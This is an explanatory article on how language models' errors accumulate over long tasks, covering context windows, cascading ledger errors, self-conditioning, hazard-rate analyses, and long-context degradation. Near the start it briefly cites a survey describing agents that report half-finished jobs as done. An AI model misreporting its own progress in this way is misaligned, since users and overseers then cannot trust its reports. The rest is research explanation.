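# Hallucination and inconsistency in language models as their context fills up over long chains of dependent steps

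## What happens when a context window fills up during a task?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, adding each piece to the text it has already taken in before producing the next. Companies now use these models for jobs that take hundreds of steps, such as repairing software or keeping a firm's books, and certain failures recur in jobs of that length. The model loses a figure it worked out an hour earlier, contradicts its own report, breaks a rule from the opening instructions, or fills a gap with an invented fact. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI systems that carry out long tasks, describes models that solve very hard problems in one go but, on a task of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or report a half-finished job as done.

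A full context window causes only some of a model's hallucinations and inconsistencies, and it is easy to work out when the window will fill. Some of these errors start long before then, and some would occur even if the window had no limit.

### Tokens and the context window

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word such as "cat", and a long word is split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token for Gemini models, so 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

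A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, and its context window is the most tokens it can process at once. The output also takes up room in the window as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, and Google's *Long context* compares it to a person's short-term memory. Early models could process about 8,000 tokens at a time, and later ones 32,000 and then 128,000. Google estimates that a million tokens is about eight average-length English novels or 50,000 lines of code.

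The comparison with human memory slightly overstates the model's abilities, because the model has no memory of the task outside its context. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a context into the next token, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything that has happened since the task began can therefore affect the next step only as text in the context.

A model can lose even its own earlier reasoning. Thinking models write out reasoning before they answer, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 and other older Claude models, Anthropic's software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new message. If the model worked out a subtotal in that reasoning but left it out of the answer, the subtotal is lost. Newer Claude models keep the old reasoning by default, which avoids that loss but fills the context window faster.

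### One turn of an agent's loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* has a shorter version: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Around the model runs a scaffold, an ordinary program that keeps the loop going, supplies the tools and decides what enters the context. (Chen and colleagues use the word "harness" for the same thing.)

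Suppose a small firm asks an agent to check its ledger against its bank statements, one month at a time. Each month opens with the previous month's closing balance.

The first request to the model contains the instructions and a description of each tool, such as one that opens files and one that adds up columns. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to open the January statement. It can't open files itself, so the scaffold opens the statement and pastes the contents into the context as a tool result. The scaffold then sends the instructions, tool descriptions, reasoning, request and statement back to the model. The model requests the ledger, and the same steps repeat with a longer context. After a few rounds it writes a January report that ends in a closing balance. All of this text is still in the context when the model starts on February.

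So the context only grows unless something removes text from it. Providers can store the processed form of text that recurs from one request to the next, which makes it cheaper to send again, but Anthropic points out that the stored text still takes up just as much of the window. The model usually doesn't get a running count of the remaining space, either. Among Claude models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive one automatically, with an update after each tool call.

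Reconciling the March accounts is a *dependent step*, one whose correct result requires the result of an earlier step, because March opens with February's closing balance. That balance is part of the *carried state*, which consists of the values, decisions and progress that must pass from one step to the next. A decision in January to book bank charges under office costs would also be part of it. A *hallucination* is a claim that the model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the context, such as a $420 payment to a printer that appears in neither the statement nor the ledger. An *inconsistency* is a conflict between an output and the model's earlier outputs, its instructions or the recorded state of the task, such as a May report that opens at $12,010 when April's closed at $12,100.

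The last two overlap, because May's opening balance is also false and so counts as a hallucination. The diagnosis depends on which record the output conflicts with and whether that record was in the model's context at the time.

### Twenty-six months of accounts

Let the window be 200,000 tokens, the size that Anthropic gives for its older models. The instructions and tool descriptions take 5,000. Each month takes 7,500: say 6,000 for the statement and the ledger, 1,000 for reasoning, and 500 for the tool requests and the report. After *n* months the context holds

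5,000 + 7,500 × *n* tokens,

which reaches exactly 200,000 at *n* = 26. There is no room for month 27.

Suppose the model swaps two digits in month 3 and writes a closing balance of $12,040 instead of $12,400, but makes no other mistakes.

| Month | Opening balance used | Net movement | Agent's closing balance | True closing balance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | +800 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 0 |
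| 2 | 10,800 | +500 | 11,300 | 11,300 | 0 |
| 3 | 11,300 | +1,100 | 12,040 | 12,400 | −360 |
| 4 | 12,040 | −300 | 11,740 | 12,100 | −360 |
| 5 | 11,740 | +650 | 12,390 | 12,750 | −360 |

The $360 error carries forward into every later month. A closing balance is the opening balance plus the month's net movement, so if the opening balance is $360 too low and the movement is right, the closing balance is also $360 too low, and it becomes the next opening balance. This spread of one wrong value through the later steps that use it is called a cascade. By month 26, one slip has made 24 of the agent's 26 balances wrong.

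The agent's score depends on how its work is graded. Checking only the final balance gives it zero. Comparing all 26 balances with the true ones gives it 2 out of 26, or 8%. Redoing each month from the opening balance the agent actually used gives it 25 correct months, or 96%. This last figure is the per-step accuracy, the share of steps done correctly when errors carried over from earlier steps are ignored. All three figures are correct for the same work, so a report that an agent "scored 8%" on a long task means very little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

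### Four failures behind one score

The wrong balances in months 4 to 26 are inherited errors. The slip in month 3 was a fresh error, and later fresh errors can go unnoticed. If the agent overlooks a $50 payment in month 10, its closing balance is $50 higher than it should be given that month's opening balance, and the gap to the true accounts shrinks from $360 to $310. Checking whether each balance matches the true one doesn't reveal the new error, because the balances are wrong both before and after month 10. Redoing month 10 from the agent's own opening balance does reveal it.

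Errors can also cancel each other out. If the agent had overlooked a $360 payment, every later balance would have been correct, and a check of the final balance would not have revealed the mistakes it made in two of the months.

The other two failures concern information from further back. In month 20, a supplier disputes an invoice from month 4, and the user asks the agent for the amount. At the start of month 20, the context holds the instructions and 19 finished months, 147,500 tokens in all, with month 4 between tokens 27,500 and 35,000. If the agent gives the wrong amount even though the invoice is there in plain text, the model has failed to use information in its context. One can test this by giving the same model only the month 4 ledger and asking again. If it then answers correctly and consistently, the surrounding text caused the error, not the question. Anthropic reports that models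 generally recall information less accurately as the context grows, though accuracy declines more gradually in some models than in others.

If the user asks the same question in month 30, the scaffold has already removed months 1 to 4 to make room for months 27 to 30. The invoice was in the removed text, so no model, however capable, could read the amount from the context. The agent might say that it no longer has the ledger, or open the file again, and neither would be an error. But it might instead make up a plausible amount. To the user, this looks the same as the failure in month 20, because both produce a wrong figure for an old invoice. Distinguishing them requires a log of what the context contained when the agent answered.

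Removal also makes the inherited error harder to correct. Through month 28, the agent could in principle reread the month 3 statement, redo the sum and find its mistake. From month 29 on, the agent still uses the wrong balance, but the statement it would need to find the mistake is no longer in the context.

The model made the fresh error and failed to use the invoice in month 20, but the scaffold removed month 4. Chen and colleagues observe that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold.

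Chen and colleagues also distinguish the number of steps, which is a property of the task, from the size of the window, which is a property of the model, and from whether information lasts from one step to a later one, which is a property of the whole system. Reconciling 26 months of accounts takes 26 dependent steps whatever the size of the window. A scaffold that passed on only the instructions and the latest closing balance would need little more than 12,500 tokens for each month and could work through decades of accounts. However, it could not answer a question about the invoice, and it would pass on the balance whether or not it was correct. An experimenter can therefore hold the length of the context steady and vary the number of dependent steps, or do the reverse.

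### When there is no room left

In month 27 the scaffold has four options.

- **Stop.** Anthropic's interface returns an error if the input alone is too long for the window, and newer Claude models that reach the limit in the middle of an answer break off there.
- **Cut.** The scaffold can drop the oldest text first, as chat applications sometimes do, or clear only the old tool results, which in the accounts would leave 1,500 tokens for each finished month and stretch the same window to 126 months.
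- **Compact.** It can replace the history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes, and let the agent continue from that.
- **Store elsewhere.** It can keep balances, rules and notes in files outside the context, for the agent to read back when it needs them.

The instructions are the oldest text in the context, so a scaffold that strictly cuts the oldest text first will delete the user's rules before any bank statements, unless its developer has exempted the instructions. None of the four options corrects the month 3 figure by itself; a file, for example, can store $12,040 as easily as $12,400.

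### How large windows are now

By late 2026 the leading models have windows about five times the size of the one in the example. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with up to 128,000 tokens of output per request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the company's new frontier model. The successor has the same three limits, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

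By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen each have a single limit of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output together, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). For Neon and Hydrogen, the notes specify that output includes the model's thinking and tool calls as well as the final response. They also give one million tokens for Meta's Muse models and up to one million for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

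A window of a million tokens holds 132 months of the accounts, or eleven years, before the scaffold has to remove anything. GPT-6 Astra would get through 122, because it would reach its input cap before the window was full. Many tasks that used to overflow now fit, and for those the fourth kind of failure, information that has been removed, need not arise. The invoice from month 4 would still be in the context in month 30, and even in month 130, when more than 900,000 tokens of later text would follow it. The slip in month 3, if nobody caught it, would have spoiled 130 balances instead of 24 by month 132.

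## Do errors merely add up, or does one mistake make the next more likely?

The mistake in month 3 makes every later balance wrong, even if the model makes no others. It doesn't show how often the model makes new mistakes, or whether having the $12,040 in its context makes it more likely to misread the next statement. If old mistakes don't make new ones more likely, the model makes new mistakes at a steady rate, and a short formula gives the length of task it can manage. If they do, long tasks go worse than the formula implies, and removing old mistakes from the context could help even when the window has plenty of room.

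The evidence is mixed. On a simple adding task, models from 2025 that answered without thinking made more mistakes when their context contained earlier mistakes, while thinking models from one family did not. In simulated household tasks, earlier failures lowered an agent's success rate by only two to four percentage points beyond the drop caused by the extra text.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model does each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error. It then completes t steps without error with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, that probability is about 61% for 50 steps.

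The horizon length H is the number of steps a model completes without error with a stated probability s, usually one half. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999. The table includes 132 steps because a window of a million tokens fits 132 months of accounts.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 132 steps | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) |
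| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | below 0.001% | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 27% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 88% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of arithmetic in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time must fail on long outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model whose per-step accuracy improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a single-step test but can do tasks ten times as long.

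The formula assumes that each step succeeds independently at the same rate p and that no error is ever repaired. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation, and their own experiments contradict the assumption of a constant rate.

### Uneven errors and repairs

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the constant rate at the level of tokens. Most tokens follow from grammar and from the words just before them, and get easier to predict as the context grows. A minority, which they call key tokens, depend on something further back, such as a fact or an earlier reference. They cite a measurement that puts the share at about 9% in natural text. If k of n tokens are key, the chance of an error-free text becomes

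P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others.

The chance of an error-free text depends heavily on how many tokens carry a real risk of error. If every token in a 1,000-token text carried an independent 1% risk, the model would write it without error about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 90 key tokens carried that risk and the rest carried almost none, it would succeed about 40% of the time. If the number of key tokens stayed at 20 however long the text became, it would succeed about 82% of the time.

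Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the assumption that errors are independent. A clumsy synonym usually has no consequences, but a wrong key token can lead to fluent text that continues the mistake, so errors cluster. They built their model from other people's findings, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

This is a good objection to LeCun's argument, which counts tokens, but it is much weaker against a formula that counts dependent steps. Every closing balance in the accounts is key, so k grows each month and the chance that the accounts are free of errors keeps shrinking. Only a task that settles its important decisions early would avoid this.

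Correcting errors also lengthens the horizon. If a model catches and corrects half of its errors before they do any harm, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 is effectively 0.995, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 138. If it corrects nine in ten, the horizon rises to 693 steps.

Models often fail to correct their own errors unaided. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with a base accuracy of 66%, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, with a base accuracy of 94%, corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's remaining errors may have been harder. Training models to correct themselves is also difficult. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to spot and fix them. Even when a trained model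 caught its own error, it often repeated it. Chen and colleagues find better results when the correction draws on something beyond the model's own judgment, such as a comparison between several candidate answers.

Failed agent runs often contained the information needed to repair the original error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the wrong information. The sample excluded runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and went on to succeed, so the figures show how repair fails but can't give a general repair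 rate.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The hazard is the probability of an error at a given step if there have been none before. Under the compounding formula, it is 1 − p at every step. A rising hazard would mean the model becomes more error-prone as a task goes on.

The research organisation METR has widely used data on how AI agents' success varies with the length of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert takes for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's results. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for those results, which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with a half-life equal to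 its 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success.

On this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, they were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord judged that close enough to the prediction, given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a wider gap across METR's models generally, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

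Ord withdrew the hypothesis on 4 February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which has a shape parameter that is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls. The agents' values clustered around 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, which would be the opposite of one mistake making the next more likely.

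But the conclusion doesn't follow from a curve of this kind. Suppose an agent faces two equally common sorts of task, and fails at 1% of steps in the easy ones and 10% in the hard ones, with neither rate changing. On the first step its average risk is 5.5%. By step 51 it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the tasks still running are nearly all easy, and the average risk is about 1.1%. The combined hazard falls steeply even though the hazard within each task is constant.

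Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that even a perfectly measured Weibull curve, or a log-logistic curve of the kind METR fits, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Under Zhao's assumptions, a Weibull shape of 0.6 implies only that the shape within a task is at least 0.6.

Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. In the example above, the agent completes a 20-step task 47% of the time. If all tasks were alike, two runs of the same task would both succeed 22% of the time. Both succeed 34% of the time because an easy task is easy in both runs. The agent also succeeds 34% of the time on a single run of 40 steps. In Zhao's model, these two rates are equal whenever the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises, two successes on a 20-step task are as likely as one success on a task of fewer than 40 steps. Zhao discusses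 two other 2026 analyses of METR's repeated runs, and by this comparison both imply shapes above 1, meaning a rising hazard. The same data therefore suggest a falling or a rising hazard, depending on how the analyst allows for differences between tasks.

Even using the repeated runs means assuming that the first 20 steps of a 40-step task are as hard as a 20-step task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, fixing the analysis in advance. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps every time. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to cause the largest part of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens for one model. Accuracy also fell when the steps did not depend on each other, so errors carried over from earlier steps can't be the whole explanation.

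### Why a falling success curve doesn't prove a rising hazard

The simplest reason success falls over longer chains is that p^t shrinks as the number of steps t grows, even if the chance p of getting each step right never changes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) makes the same point about the step at which a model first fails. To show that the risk of failure at each step rises along the chain, one must show at least that success falls faster than p^t.

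*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares success on short and long tasks across 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it managed 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that persist once an agent has made them. But average success over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5% over the same increase in length, while the same calculation applied to the average predicts 34%. Averaging strong and weak models together could explain some of that difference, because it makes success fall more slowly with length, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

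Faster decay can also have another cause. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that involve finding a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that need at least 10 moves and 34% of those that need at least 30. A constant error rate would have given 47%, and Guo and colleagues propose a rate that grows with each step. But longer puzzles may also be harder to plan. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the rate from overall accuracy and didn't measure it directly on runs whose earlier steps were all correct.

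A better test would supply the plan, keep every step equally hard, and score each step on its own.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues built such a test in 2025. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one or more of the words, and the model looks up their values, adds them to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user first names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the user then names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the new total is −39.

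The task separates execution (carrying out steps) from planning (choosing and ordering them). The user's words are the plan, and the dictionary contains everything the model needs to know, so a wrong total cannot come from a bad strategy or a missing fact.

They first tested the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion weights, with one word per turn and no thinking. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy (the share of attempts still free of errors) within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although most had little room to improve on the first step.

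Per-step accuracy also declined. Inherited errors can't explain a drop in this measure, so the decline is evidence against a constant p.

The models were nearly perfect over many turns when they had to do only one part of the step, either looking up a number or adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Badly formatted answers accounted for a small share of the errors in most models. The difficulty seems to be maintaining the total while doing something else.

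### Length or earlier mistakes?

As the turns go by, the context gets longer and accumulates wrong totals. Either change could lower accuracy, and in an ordinary run the two happen together.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors by writing the chat history themselves. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of these wrong, and scored the model's next answer. When the history contained no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 was due to length. They then kept the number of turns at 100 and raised the share of wrong answers. The context stayed about as long, so any further drop was due to the errors.

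Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a history with no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

The two effects responded differently to model size. Three of the largest non-thinking models of the time, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone had almost no effect over that distance. But they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues see a link to earlier work on hallucinations that snowball, and suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Training rewards a model for predicting how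 a text is likely to continue, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

### Thinking models

The thinking versions of Qwen3 did not self-condition, meaning that errors in their history did not make further errors more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Thinking models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The software also removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers.

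Writing out the steps doesn't by itself stop earlier errors from making later ones more likely. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still did worse after a history with errors. This evidence is weaker than the other results, because the researchers had to invent flawed reasoning to go with the wrong answers, and there are many ways to do that.

Thinking also made a large difference to how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, none managed more than six. With thinking, the figures were:

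| Model | Steps in a single turn |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Under the compounding formula, Gemini's 120 steps correspond to an accuracy of about 99.8% per step, and GPT-5's 2,176 steps to about 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step thus corresponds to 18 times as many steps.

A model can in principle add many numbers in parallel, so 2,176 words need not mean 2,176 steps in a row. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried a version with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Models without written reasoning couldn't multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped a great deal. All the models in the table date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.

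### Three attempted fixes

Sinha and colleagues tested self-checking by telling the models to check the previous total at each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Majority voting helped only slightly. Gemma3 12B produced several answers at each turn, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would have, and the most common answer became the total. Voting removes random slips, but it can't remove an error that the history makes likely, because all the votes come from the same history.

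A sliding window, which kept only the most recent turns in the context, worked much better. The model lasted longer with smaller windows. Because a sliding window both shortens the context and removes old mistakes, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The method also suits this task unusually well, since the next step needs only the latest total. It has the same drawbacks as passing on only the latest closing balance in the accounts.

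Cutting more of the history can also remove the information needed to correct an error. *LEAD* (2026) proposes a compromise for long algorithmic puzzles. It divides the task into short stretches, validates each by looking a few steps ahead, and combines predictions where the stretches overlap. This is meant to isolate the stretches enough to keep errors from spreading, while leaving enough nearby context to correct them.

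### Does it happen in real agents?

The running sum is a synthetic task, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. To check their findings against more realistic tasks, they read annotated failures from GAIA (questions for a general assistant), ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and WebShop (a simulated online shop), looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the attempt failed. They estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are judgments based on descriptions of failed runs, without comparison runs in which the history was edited. They therefore can't show whether an agent repeated a mistake because the earlier mistake was in its context or because the task was still hard for it.

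Wang, An and colleagues (2026) later made a comparison of that kind on ALFWorld in *The Cost of Failure*. They first measured how the success rate of Qwen3-8B varied with the share of its history taken up by failed actions and their error messages. The model succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no such text, and in 6.7% of runs where it made up at least 40% of the history. However, harder tasks cause more failures, so this gap is weak evidence that the failure text itself lowered the success rate.

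They then paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged. In parallel runs they inserted the same number of neutral turns, matched in length. The agent had the same number of actions left in each case. The table shows the percentage-point loss in success rate compared with an unaltered history.

| Pause | Turns inserted | Loss with failures | Loss with neutral text | Difference |
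| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter through | 1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| A quarter through | 2 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| A quarter through | 3 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The last column is the best available estimate of how much the failures themselves lowered this agent's success. The effect is real but modest, and it doesn't clearly grow with the number of failures. With three insertions, the extra text alone accounts for about two thirds of the loss. Some natural runs contain far more than three failures, so the experiment can't show how much of the 33-point gap is due to self-conditioning. Deleting two existing failures raised success by 13.6 to 20 points, but that also shortened the context, and only some runs contained two failures to delete.

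Wang and colleagues also compared newer models' runs with and without errors. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of its ALFWorld runs without errors and 33.3% of those with errors. They didn't edit those histories, so this comparison has the same problem as the one based on Qwen3-8B's natural runs.

A test of longer written answers gave a similar result to the running sum. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) used tasks with a single correct answer made of many small parts, such as the entries of a matrix, and changed whether earlier parts were correct. Earlier errors and longer answers each made later errors more likely, though the effect of length was limited. The overall correctness of the answer so far mattered more than whether the nearest parts were right.

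### What a model copies from its mistakes

A model may repeat a mistake by copying it from its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that have just seen a tool call fail. Before the failure, that call was not the most likely next action on any test item, but afterward it was on many. Copying would also make the correct call more likely, since the two calls usually differ in only one name or value, but the failed call's probability rose more.

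A follow-up paper, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), complicates this. It reports that writing a failed move into the record pulls the move's probability towards a level that depends little on how likely it was before. A move that the model would never have chosen becomes more likely, while a mistake it was already inclined to make becomes less likely but remains possible.

Experiments that insert errors could exaggerate the effect of a model's natural ones, because an inserted error is often one that the model wouldn't have made, and such errors do the most harm when they are in the record. The games study is a reason for caution about the size of self-conditioning, but it doesn't refute the effect. It looked at whether models repeat a particular move, while Sinha and colleagues looked at accuracy in general.

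### When the mistake is also in a file

None of these studies repeats the running-sum experiment, with its edited histories, on the leading models of late 2026. The closest test on newer models covers a slightly different case, in which software cleans up an agent's history but the mistake remains in the files or databases the agent changed.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 tasks at a point where an agent had stored a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. Both models inherited another model's mistakes, so this is not strictly a test of self-conditioning.

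When the researchers added a truthful note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value, the new agent got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a neutral note of the same length. In other runs, they rewrote the history to show the first agent storing the correct value from the start, but left the wrong value in storage. The score fell from 50% with the original history to 44% with the rewritten one.

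In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the chat history, so correcting the history corrects the total. An agent's mistakes often exist outside the history too. Suppose the scaffold changes $12,040 to $12,400 in the transcript of the accounts, but the agent has already saved $12,040 in a spreadsheet. With the corrected transcript, the agent has less reason to open the spreadsheet and fix it.

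## Does a longer context by itself make a model less accurate?

A longer context by itself makes most models less accurate. When researchers kept a question the same and added only irrelevant text, nearly all the models they tested in 2025 became less accurate, some after a few thousand tokens. The best models of late 2026 can find a passage among several hundred thousand tokens almost without error, but many models still do worse as the context grows on tasks that require combining or updating information.

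Researchers call this fall in accuracy on a task of fixed difficulty *long-context degradation* or, informally, context rot. It appeared in the running-sum experiment even when the history contained no errors. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) traces to late 2024 the hope that, with large enough windows, developers could put everything into the context and rely on the model to pick out what was relevant. If length itself lowers accuracy, developers instead have a reason to remove old text long before the window is full.

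### A longer test is usually a harder test

Suppose the user of the accounting agent asks for the amount of the month 4 invoice at the start of month 5 and again at the start of month 20. The question and the evidence are the same both times, and only the amount of other text differs. If the user instead asks for the total bank charges so far, the model has to add up 4 months of charges the first time and 19 the second. A worse answer in month 20 could then come from the extra text or the extra addition.

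Many long-context tests resemble the second question. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) gives GraphWalks as an example. In this OpenAI test, the model must search a network of randomly labelled nodes outward from one node, first to its neighbours and then to theirs. A longer input means a larger network, which takes more searching, so a drop in score on longer inputs can't show how much of the drop is due to length itself.

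To test whether length alone makes a model less accurate, researchers usually keep the question and the text that answers it fixed, then add filler. In the best-known early version, the needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long document. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models had the most trouble with information near the middle of the context and the least with information at either end. *RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024) added harder tasks, such as following a chain of variables or answering from several documents.

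By then a model could do very well on the simple test and still struggle with the harder ones. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.4% with 4,000 tokens of context and 88.2% with 128,000. On another, its score fell from 71.2% to 63.2%. Similarly, *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant text clearly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages, but made little difference on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer.

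### Eighteen models and a growing haystack

Hong and colleagues work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software. This software picks out the relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, so Chroma benefits if people believe that long contexts work badly. However, the company published the code for its experiments.

The July 2025 study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the main experiment, the filler was either essays by the investor Paul Graham or scientific papers. For each kind of filler, the researchers wrote one question and eight alternative answers, some close to the question's wording and others only loosely related to it. They hid one answer at a time in the filler, at 11 positions and in contexts of 8 lengths.

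With little filler, the stronger models found even the loosely worded answers. Accuracy fell as the filler grew, and it fell faster for the loosely worded answers. The question and answer stayed the same, so the drop can't be due to their becoming harder. The answer's position in the context made no notable difference, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*, though Hong and colleagues claim this only for their own simple task.

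They then added *distractors*, sentences that almost answer the question. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with context length. This is worrying for agents because their histories are full of near matches. The accounts might contain twenty invoices from the same supplier that differ only in date and amount.

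The order of the filler's sentences also mattered. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy was higher when the researchers shuffled the sentences at random than when they left the essays and papers intact. Both versions had the same sentences and the same length, so length can't be the only factor. Hong and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. They don't have an explanation for the result.

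A more realistic comparison used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once from the full record, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. Letting them think before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates it needed weren't in the chat history, although they were.

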